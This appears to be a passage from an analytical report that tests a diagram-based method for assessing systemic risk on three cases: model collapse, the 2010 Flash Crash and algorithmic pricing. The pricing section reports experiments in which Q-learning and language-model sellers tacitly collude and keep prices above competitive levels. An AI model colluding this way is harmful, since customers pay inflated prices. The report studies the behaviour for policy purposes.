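| Delay | the time between one model and the next | the time between one model and the next |
| Type in the study | IIa, stable | IIb, unstable |
| Expected effect | the quality of web text holds steady | hallucinations increase on the web and in the models |

The types and expected effects come from Darius and colleagues, who give no figures for either example. A rough calculation shows how much the stable case depends on the people who make the corrections. Suppose each new model repeats every error in its training text and adds 10 new ones per 1,000 statements. People then remove a fixed share *h* of all the errors before the next model learns from the text. If *e* is the number of errors left per 1,000 statements, then

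*e*(next generation) = (1 − *h*) · (*e*(this generation) + 10).

Starting from text without errors, this gives:

| Share of errors removed | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | keeps growing |
| 10% | 9 | 17 | 37 | 59 | 90 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 10 | 10 |

Removing even one error in ten makes the system stable, but it settles at 90 errors per 1,000 statements, which few readers would call good quality. A type IIa label means only that the errors will stop increasing. During the first two generations, this case is also hard to tell apart from the one without correction, so early measurements might not be enough to identify a system's type.

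The result also depends on whether people remove more errors when there are more. If they can remove only 6 per 1,000 statements in each generation, however many there are, correction provides no negative feedback, and the number of errors rises by 4 each generation without settling. A structure diagram would not show this difference, because the same people correct the same text in both cases.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

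Researchers have studied this training loop since at least 2023 under the name "model collapse". The best-known paper is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises collapse as having an early stage, in which errors build up and the models drift away from the original data, and a late stage, in which rare events disappear for good.

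When models train on the output of earlier models, rare events are lost first. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model produces 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, a successor that only copies the frequencies it has seen will never produce the phrase, and neither will any later model. Common phrases are very unlikely to vanish this way, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

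This mechanism depends on each model learning only from the one before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that in many early studies, including the 2023 experiments by Shumailov's team, each generation's output replaced the previous data and the amount of data stayed the same. Real training sets had been growing, from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore compared the effects of replacing the old data and of adding the new data to it.

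They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model then learned either from that collection alone or from all the collections so far, including the original. When models learned only from the latest collection, each generation became worse at predicting original stories it had not seen. By the eighth generation, one model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When models learned from all the collections, their prediction error stayed level or fell.

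The second group of models had more text to learn from, so the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with ever larger amounts of generated text. The models still got worse, though more slowly. This suggests that keeping the original stories mattered, and not just having more text.

The results were less clear for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, the generated faces eventually all looked alike. With accumulation, the error still rose, but much more slowly, and the faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. The team also mentions an earlier study in which a different image generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. They leave the reason for these differences to future research.

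They explain the main contrast with a simpler model, linear regression. Each data point consists of *d* input numbers, *x*, and an output

*y* = *x* · *w* + noise,

where *w* is a list of true weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from *T* data points. It then generates *T* new outputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, for the next model to learn from. The test error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and the true values, not counting the noise. For independent inputs of equal variance, and *T* at least *d* + 2, the error of the *n*th model is

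with replacement: σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) · *n*

with accumulation: σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had already proved the first formula, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the second. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error never exceeds the first model's by more than about 64%.

When the new data replace the old, each model starts from its predecessor's mistaken weights and adds a full dose of new noise. When the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the training set. Its noise therefore shifts the weights by 1/*n* as much, and adds 1/*n*² as much to the squared error. The variant with growing amounts of purely generated data falls in between. Its noise adds 1/*n* in each generation, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. With 10 inputs, 111 data points and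 a noise variance of 1, the errors are:

| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by a growing amount of generated data | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

These results count against the study's type IIb example. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call accumulation a pessimistic scenario, in which large amounts of generated text reach the web and developers collect all of it for training. Darius and colleagues expect this kind of uncurated crawling to cause steady decline. But in the regression model and the story experiments, the decline occurred only when generated data replaced the old data, even though nobody corrected anything whether the data were replaced or accumulated. The drawing is the same in both cases because the agents and the connections between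 them are the same. The cases differ in how long the training set keeps its contents, so assessors should record what each component stores, and for how long, when they list the components.

The experiments do not directly test the claim about hallucinations. They measured how well models predicted the original text, and a children's story contains few facts to get wrong. *SynthSentry* (2026) refers to fluency and factual accuracy diverging in language models that learn from their own output, so a model might stay fluent while becoming less accurate. The "real" stories in TinyStories also came from language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps, but not whether human authorship matters. The largest model tested had 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

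### How much human text is enough

Within months, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) countered this with a proof, for a simplified type of model, that mixing real and generated data generally does not prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. It also found that larger models degrade more when the generated data differ substantially from the real data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this literature, a generated share as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving.

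The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, and they list three other uses: convergence on a few typical outputs, a drift towards uniformity, and the amplification of flaws introduced by earlier models. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data. A model can easily do worse in that comparison while its error stays bounded, as happens in the regression example, where the hundredth model is 63% worse than the first. Risk assessors need to know whether the damage will stop growing and, if it does, how bad it will be by then.

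*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extended the π²/6 result beyond linear regression. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) stressed that when generated data accumulate, the share of real data also falls towards zero, though gradually. It argued that a lasting share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studied maximum likelihood estimation, a standard method that picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It proved that, under common assumptions, accumulating data avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, as long as each generation has enough data. The amount needed grows very slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructed cases in which the same method works with real data but collapses arbitrarily quickly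 once generated data start to accumulate. It describes these cases as artificial, but they show that two systems with the same loop and the same storage rule can have opposite outcomes because the models inside their agents have different statistical properties.

Work in 2026 has mostly turned to practical questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued training on real human data as the standard remedy, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data is not enough, and treats the amount required as an open question. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers collapse inevitable when there is no real data, which fits the results for replacement. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that models become more fragile when their synthetic data come from only a few sources, so an assessor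 would want to know whether apparently separate writers all use the same model.

Any remedy that filters out generated text or keeps its share low depends on telling it apart from human text. *SynthSentry* notes that the earlier studies describe how collapse unfolds but give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. This problem also affects the study's type IIa example, because people can correct only the errors they find, and they have fewer clues when nothing shows which pages a model wrote.

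The drawing showed the right loop and would have given developers a good reason to check what their training sets contained. But they could not have predicted from it whether quality would collapse, level off or hardly change, because that depends on whether old data stay in the set, how the model learns and how many errors people remove.

### Syntax without semantics

Darius and colleagues say that Agentology has a syntax but no semantics. It has symbols and ways of connecting them, but no formal rules that determine what a finished diagram implies. Two analysts can therefore draw the same diagram and disagree about what it predicts, and no calculation on the diagram could show who is right. The line for information, for example, can also mean delegation, so an analyst would draw the same line whether one program tells another the price or orders it to buy, although the order has far more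 influence. Darius and colleagues hope that a notation with semantics would allow formal research into patterns of systemic risk.

*Modular design patterns for neural-symbolic integration* (Mossakowski, 2022) partly closed a similar gap in Boxology. It formally defines what makes one pattern a more detailed version of another, and how small patterns combine into larger ones. Software can now check whether a pattern is well formed and work out the combinations. A similar tool for Agentology could catch missing or impossible connections, but it would accept both versions of the training loop, because replacing old data and adding to it are equally well formed.

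Structure alone does not predict the effect, as the study accepts, so the semantics would also have to cover what each component stores, how each agent responds and how long each influence takes. A diagram with all these details would be close to a simulation program, and assessors would have to run it to learn the outcome, at least for behaviour that is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

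## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

A loop in a stock market can complete in less than a second, compared with months for the training loop in the last section. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. No news explained either movement. The Flash Crash, as it became known, suits the diagram method well because investigators could trace trades to accounts and the program they most suspected followed a one-line rule.

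The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share trading. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length and add their own analysis of the trading records.

### From one sell order to hundreds of shares

The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because they profit on the contracts if shares fall. A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

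Times in the table are New York time. The start and size of the steep fall come from Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a different paper also titled *The Flash Crash*. The other entries come from the official report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Prices are unusually volatile and buy orders are thinning out |
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell |
| About 2:42 | The steep fall begins, and the E-mini loses nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
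| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it started |

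At first, many of the contracts were bought by high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade constantly but hold little at a time. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which had made up about a third of E-mini volume over the previous three days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. During the fall, however, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

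Arbitrageurs probably bought many of the rest. They profit from price gaps between markets, so they bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This shifted selling pressure from the E-mini to the stock market.

Meanwhile, the high-frequency traders were passing contracts among themselves. According to the CFTC and SEC report, they traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half the total volume, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

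Many share-trading firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. After those firms stopped, some sell orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that nobody expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

### Why a volume rule can speed itself up

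A seller who wants to avoid moving the price has good reason to watch volume, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. But volume counts trades, so ten resales of the same contract add ten trades without adding a buyer who will hold it.

Let *s*(*t*) be the number of contracts that the program sells in minute *t*, and *B* the volume that would have occurred without it. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, including the first sale. The total volume is then *B* + *k* · *s*(*t*), and the program's sales in the next minute are

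*s*(*t*+1) = 0.09 · (*B* + *k* · *s*(*t*)).

Each contract sold in one minute therefore adds 0.09 · *k* contracts to the next minute's sales. Sales level off at 0.09 · *B* / (1 − 0.09 · *k*) if *k* is below about 11, and grow every minute if it is above that. Kirilenko and colleagues report an average of just under 100 contracts a second for the three days before the crash, so *B* = 6,000 a minute is a reasonable figure for a calm market.

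| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Sales in minute 1 | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 593 | 593 | 593 |
| 5 | 540 | 964 | 981 | 982 |
| 10 | 540 | 2,211 | 3,517 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 540 | 3,168 | 7,823 | keeps growing |

In the first row, selling all 75,000 contracts would take about two hours. The real program sold about 35,000 in its first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. The loop may not explain the whole difference, because 6 May was a busy day for other reasons, and nobody has measured *k*. The calculation shows that the traders' quick reselling could make the program sell several times faster, even though none of them knew the program existed.

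CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence, because a program set to sell 9% of volume will end up near 9% however much of that volume its own sales have generated.

### The falling price and the five-second pause

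Fast selling cannot fully explain the crash, because the program kept selling until about 2:51, according to the CFTC and SEC report. Buyers had returned, so the price recovered even while the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts, more than half of the order.

This points to a second loop, in which falling prices cause further falls. When the price falls quickly, some traders withdraw their buy orders or reach the limit of what they will hold, so sellers have to accept lower prices. Stop orders strengthen the loop by selling automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. In its testimony on the crash, CME Group described a fall of 12.75 index points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The last 6 points of that fall took about 5 milliseconds, as stop orders for about 400 contracts were filled.

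Both loops are top-down, because traders respond to the volume and price of the whole market, and both amplify the original change. The fall is therefore Type IIb in Fromm's scheme. The traders interacted almost entirely indirectly, because the exchange publishes orders and trades without naming the traders.

The pause added negative feedback. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software stops trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points. For five seconds, traders can place, change or cancel orders but cannot trade. An auction then sets a new starting price. Unlike a thermostat, this mechanism does not respond to small price movements, but it interrupts a large one completely. A market with such a pause has both positive and negative feedback, which is closer to Fromm's Type IIIa, the type to which he assigns real stock markets.

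CME Group says the pause let traders restore the missing buy orders. The pause could have had little effect on the volume rule, because it lasted five seconds and the program measured volume over a minute. If the pause worked, it acted on the price loop, without changing any trader's program.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that public reports of trades in SPY began to arrive later and later around the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not tell which prices were current, and returned when they could. The delay may instead have been just a symptom of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary but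 not sufficient for the recovery. The pause and the labels came so close together that timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

### Disagreement over the cause

The best-known dispute is over the role of the high-frequency traders, and one research team has changed its emphasis. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded. In a 2014 draft, the team wrote that the traders contributed by demanding to trade ahead of others. In the published version, the team stresses that the traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

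These statements are compatible. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders did 34% of the selling that used up existing buy orders, but 55% of it just before the best available buying price dropped. They were good at taking the last buy orders at a given price, and they did much the same on 6 May. This is fairly harmless when thousands of other buy orders are waiting, but probably much less so when there are few. A regulator who had tested these programs on an ordinary day would have seen the behaviour and had little reason to object. The data cover only completed trades, so they cannot show whether the same firms also cancelled buy orders during the fall.

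Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far the sell order would have moved prices. Their formula is based on about 400,000 orders for US shares and adjusts for the faster pace of trading in the futures market. It predicts a fall of 0.61%, against an actual fall of 5.12%. They suggest that unusually rapid selling may have magnified the effect. On these figures, the size of the order explains about an eighth of the crash, and the feedback loops could explain much of the rest.

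Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the arbitrageurs. In a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, they present what they call suggestive evidence that trading between markets broke down, so that a large seller in one market could reach only the buyers there. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that prices had stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. Their account complicates the idea of contagion, because the link between futures and shares that carried the selling into the stock market also gave the seller access to more buyers. The loss of that link may have done more harm than the contagion.

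According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, US authorities later also accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in the United Kingdom, of placing large sell orders that he never meant to complete, to push the price down. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that these orders caused the crash, because they were far from the current price, and the researchers found little or no relationship between orders at that distance and later price movements. They agree with the official report, and their simulation produces a similar crash from a large sell order and poor market conditions. They concede that some programs might have been monitoring distant orders, since nobody outside the firms knows what the programs did.

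Each account leads to a different drawing.

| Account | Change to the diagram |
|---|---|
| CFTC and SEC | The sell order starts the process, and traders' responses amplify it |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | High-frequency traders keep one rule throughout, with a limit on what they hold |
| Kyle and Obizhaeva | The sell order needs a speed as well as a size |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The line between the futures and share markets disappears during the fall |
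| Aldrich and colleagues | The feed of share trades becomes a component with a growing delay, and the line from Sarao's orders to the price is very weak |

Only two of these changes, the missing line and the delayed feed, concern the connections or components. The others concern how strongly or how fast agents act, which Agentology can record only in a written note.

### Trading pauses after 2010 and the prospect of AI herding

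The E-mini had an automatic pause on 6 May, but there was no common pause for individual shares. Within weeks, the SEC's chair said the agency was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. CME Group also called for an end to stub quotes and for uniform rules on cancelling obviously mistaken trades. The SEC banned stub quotes later that year. Since 2013, US exchanges have kept each share's price within a band around its recent average and paused trading if the price stays at the edge.

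Regulators also lowered the threshold for pausing trading across the whole market. The old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow, so it did not stop trading on 6 May, when the main indices were 9 to 10% down at their lowest. The new threshold, a 7% fall in the S&P 500, would have been low enough to pause trading that day.

A pause in trading changes how the agents interact without changing the agents themselves, so regulators do not need to know how each program works. But traders who expect prices to reach the threshold for a pause may rush to sell before trading stops, which would add a positive feedback loop just above the level where the pause's negative feedback begins.

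A pause also helps only if somebody wants to buy when it ends. Financial authorities worry that AI could make buyers harder to find by making traders more alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using more advanced AI trading strategies might take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. Darius and colleagues examine similar herding in electricity markets.

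The Flash Crash gives this concern only partial support. The market crashed even though the sell program, the high-frequency traders and the arbitrageurs followed quite different strategies. But that variety may explain why the market recovered within minutes, because some investors were still willing to buy when prices looked too low. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up existing orders to investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. If many of those investors handed their decisions to the same language model, they might all leave the market at once, and a five-second trading pause would help little.

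### What a diagram could have shown beforehand

| | The Flash Crash |
|---|---|
| Agents | the sell program, high-frequency traders, slower intermediaries, arbitrageurs, long-term investors, staff who supervise trading systems |
| Components | lists of waiting orders, price and volume feeds, stop orders, the exchange's pause |
| Interactions | almost all indirect, through prices, volumes and waiting orders |
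| Feedback | positive through volume and price; negative through the pause |
| Type | IIb during the fall |

Someone who drew a diagram of this system in April 2010 could have found both positive feedback loops and warned that a volume rule with no price limit was dangerous, but could not have predicted when a crash would come or how deep it would be. According to Nautilus, firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. The diagram would be the same for all of these trades. 6 May differed in how few buy orders were left and how quickly contracts changed hands, and both have to be measured while the market is open.

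The warning would still have been useful. CME Group had installed its pause before the crash to prevent chains of stop orders, without needing to predict this sell order.

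## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Pricing algorithms can lead a market to settle at prices above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements and has been lenient towards tacit collusion, partly because it was thought to be very hard for people to achieve. It may be easier for programs that set prices.

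### Why a seller might not undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simple simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each round both set a price at the same moment, and customers buy from one of them or not at all. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, the two together earn as much as possible. Their demand formula gives these profits per round for 100 potential customers:

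| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| The first cuts to 1.66, the second stays at 1.92 | 41.17 | 19.99 |

Undercutting earns the first seller an extra 7.42 in one round. If the second seller then drops to the competitive price and the first has to follow, each earns 11.46 less than before the undercutting in every round of the price war. One round would outweigh the gain, provided the first seller values profit in the next round and expects the retaliation.

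Calvano and colleagues measure how far sellers get towards monopoly profits by the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. If each seller earned 32 per round, it would be (32 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 9.71 / 11.46, or about 85%.

### Collusion by trial and error

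The sellers in the experiment were programs that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. For each of the 225 possible pairs of remembered prices, it kept a score for every price it might charge next, which makes 3,375 scores. A score estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updated the score it had just used:

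new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (profit this round + δ · best score in the new situation).

In the main experiment α was 0.15, so the latest result made up 15% of the new score, and δ was 0.95, so profit one round later counted for 95% as much as profit now. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest scores. They exchanged no messages and were given no information about demand and no instructions to collude.

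The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Most sessions ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across all the learning settings they tried. It was 85% in the main experiment, and fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Economists count high prices as collusion only if sellers reward high prices and punish cuts. To test for this, the researchers waited until prices had settled, forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, and then let both return to their learned strategies. The other program cut its price in the next round. Both then raised their prices step by step, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven rounds. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut reduced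 the undercutting program's long-run profits by 3 to 4% on average in these sessions, and across all sessions it was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

The programs competed when collusion was not a rational strategy. Programs without memory could not punish a rival's price cut, and their profit gain was small. When δ was 0.35, which gave profits from later rounds little weight, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to about 12 percentage points of that gain could come from the coarse grid of prices, which did not include the exact competitive price.

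### Changing the model or its instructions

Q-learning is slow. At one setting the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average, which would take about eight years if they set a new price every five minutes. Language models have learned a lot from text before they set their first price, so they might collude much sooner.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two sellers run by GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each seller saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each seller to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In one version of the instructions, they also told it to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor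 usually increases sales.

A shopkeeper could have written either version without any thought of collusion, yet both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the first version but averaged 28.62 under the second, a profit gain of 55%. The extra information about demand does not explain the difference, because sellers with the first version also answered "yes" every time the researchers asked whether they would sell more by undercutting.

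In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of 43%. Collusion therefore persisted with a much more capable model, but it was weaker than with GPT-4.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared inexpensive models from four companies in a market with four sellers. All the models received the same instructions, and each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 79% for Anthropic's Claude, 72% for Google's Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for OpenAI's GPT.

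The GPT sellers' profit gain was negative because many customers bought nothing, not because the sellers competed. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05 in this market. No other market in the experiment was as expensive, but an assessor who looked only at the profit gain would conclude that this one was the most competitive.

In each of the following comparisons, the connections between the sellers stay the same and a component or setting inside them changes.

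| Experiment | What changes inside the sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, two sellers | value placed on the next round (δ): 0.95 or 0.35 | 85% or 16% |
| Fish and colleagues, two sellers | instructions: first or second version | close to 100%, or 55% |
| Lee, four sellers | language model: Claude or DeepSeek | 79% or 24% |

Someone who knew only that the sellers could see one another's prices could not have predicted any of these differences.

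Lee's results give limited support to the idea that collusion breaks down when competitors buy their software from different companies. Markets with one seller per model had an average profit gain of 2%, but markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92%, higher than either model alone. With 20 runs per combination, none of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets is statistically significant after Lee's correction for making seven comparisons. *Institutional AI* (2026) also compared models from different companies, in markets where firms choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but a mechanism that enforced rules from outside did.

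### Collusion or poor learning

Some researchers suspect that the programs charge high prices because they have not learned properly. If so, firms would soon replace them, or smarter rivals would exploit them. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that too little experimentation can produce outcomes that look like collusion. Lee also cites Asker and colleagues, who found that the result depends on whether a program learns what it would have earned at other prices.

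Calvano and colleagues considered in 2020 whether such high prices might be a mistake rather than collusion. They noted that in an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than programs that had both. Programs without memory could not punish anyone, so their high prices were probably a mistake. In Calvano and colleagues' own main experiment, both programs ended up with the best possible response to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average a program lost only 0.2% by not responding perfectly. Profits were also higher at settings where the punishment was harsher. Together with the forced price cuts, this is good evidence that these programs colluded, but it does not show that programs with a better way of learning would do the same.

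The evidence of punishment is weaker for language models. Fish and colleagues found that when a competitor's price was 1.00 lower, a seller's next price was on average 0.10 lower under the first version of the instructions and 0.02 lower under the second. A seller also tended to stay near its own last price, so the 0.10 response would grow to about 0.20 if the competitor's price stayed low. Even that response is too mild to deter undercutting. In the two-seller market above, a seller who cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there would still earn about 39 per round, compared with 33.75 without the cut. However, the measured responses are averages over ordinary rounds, and sellers may respond more sharply to unusually large cuts.

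Sellers may also keep prices high because they expect a punishment that would never come. To test this, the researchers restarted the simulations from an early round and replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller then set a price 0.039 higher on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Written plans therefore affect prices, but the effects are small. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

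Lee's results also suggest inertia. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own price, but after that they did so only about a fifth of the time. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices settled at the sellers' opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. Successful colluders would not choose that price. Some of what researchers call collusion among language models is therefore probably a tendency to leave settled prices unchanged. Customers pay too much in either case, but a firm has more reason to fix inertia, because inertia also reduces its own profits.

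### Petrol stations and rents

In a field study of German petrol stations reported by Lee, Assad and colleagues found that margins in local two-station markets rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this if the effect depends on the two programs responding to each other. But we cannot tell from higher margins how the programs respond, and learned punishment is only one possibility. Lee also cites research by Brown and MacKay in which all sellers' prices rose when some could change prices faster than others.

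The best-known legal dispute concerns RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Landlords allegedly shared commercially sensitive data through the software and aligned their rents by following its recommendations, without explicitly agreeing to do so. Darius and colleagues described the case as ongoing in December 2025.

The alleged arrangement is quite different from the experiments, where each seller had its own program and learned only from public prices. Darius and colleagues compare such a case to a wheel, with the supplier's algorithm as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. If one supplier advised all the landlords, none would have to learn how the others respond to a rent cut. Structural analysis is more useful here than it is for separate programs, because the landlords share the supplier's software. Listing that shared component would prompt an assessor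 to ask whose data it uses.

### Stable prices that are too high

Darius and colleagues class tacit collusion as type IIb, or unstable emergence. In their account, one firm tries a higher price, its competitor follows, and the first firm takes this as a sign that it can go higher. They expect that small changes in market conditions could break the pattern.

The positive feedback in this account may well describe how prices rise, but not what happens after they settle. Calvano and colleagues checked what their trained programs would do from all 225 possible pairs of starting prices. In 92% of sessions, every pair led back to the same high prices or the same cycle of prices. Random changes in demand did not restore competition either, although they reduced the profit gain to between 70% and 80%. A pattern that returns after almost any disturbance to prices is stable, and the responses that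 bring it back are negative feedback, so it fits Fromm's type IIa much better.

Prices return to their high level less directly than a thermostat restores a temperature. When one program had to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.66, the other went down to about 1.54, and in the same round the first lowered its own price further, to about 1.58. Prices therefore moved further from their usual high level before returning to it. This could be described as short-term positive feedback with long-term negative feedback, which is how Darius and colleagues describe type IIIa. Calvano and colleagues see the extra drop as a sign of deliberate punishment, because a system that was only drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away first.

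For some language models, even negative feedback may not be needed to keep prices stable. Lee's all-Claude markets settled in 19 of 20 runs, although the sellers rarely responded to undercutting after the opening rounds. Prices seem to have been stable mainly because the sellers left them unchanged.

Collusion weakens when the sellers change. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took, though not quite to its old level. When a seller entered and left the market at random, the profit gain stayed below 60%. Darius and colleagues are therefore right that collusion can be fragile, but the experiments suggest that new competitors threaten it, not small price changes.

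Darius and colleagues look for systemic risk mainly in type IIb, so an assessor who did the same and correctly classified the settled market as stable would have no reason to examine it further. Yet customers who pay 1.78 instead of 1.47 pay 21% more in every round. For electricity or housing, such an overcharge could be a systemic risk.

Stability makes a harmful pattern worse because the pattern persists. Prices that are steadily too high can look like an orderly market, whereas a crash attracts attention and may correct itself, as the 2010 crash did. Stable high prices are also harder to bring down. If an authority forced one seller to cut its price once, prices would rise again within a few rounds. Keeping them down would take a lasting change, such as a new competitor or outside enforcement.

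Assessors should therefore record the level at which a system settles, and who bears the cost, separately from whether it is stable. They may not be able to judge the level from prices alone, because people outside the firms may not know the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain pricing programs and test them in simulated versions of the industry. The authorities could then repeat the forced price cut, which would be difficult with human managers.

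| | Pricing algorithms |
|---|---|
| Agents | pricing programs, the firms that use them, customers |
| Components | language models or score tables, instructions, memory, price data; in the RealPage case, shared software |
| Interactions | direct, as sellers observe one another's prices; indirect, through customers' choices |
| Feedback | positive while sellers follow one another upwards; mainly negative once prices have settled |
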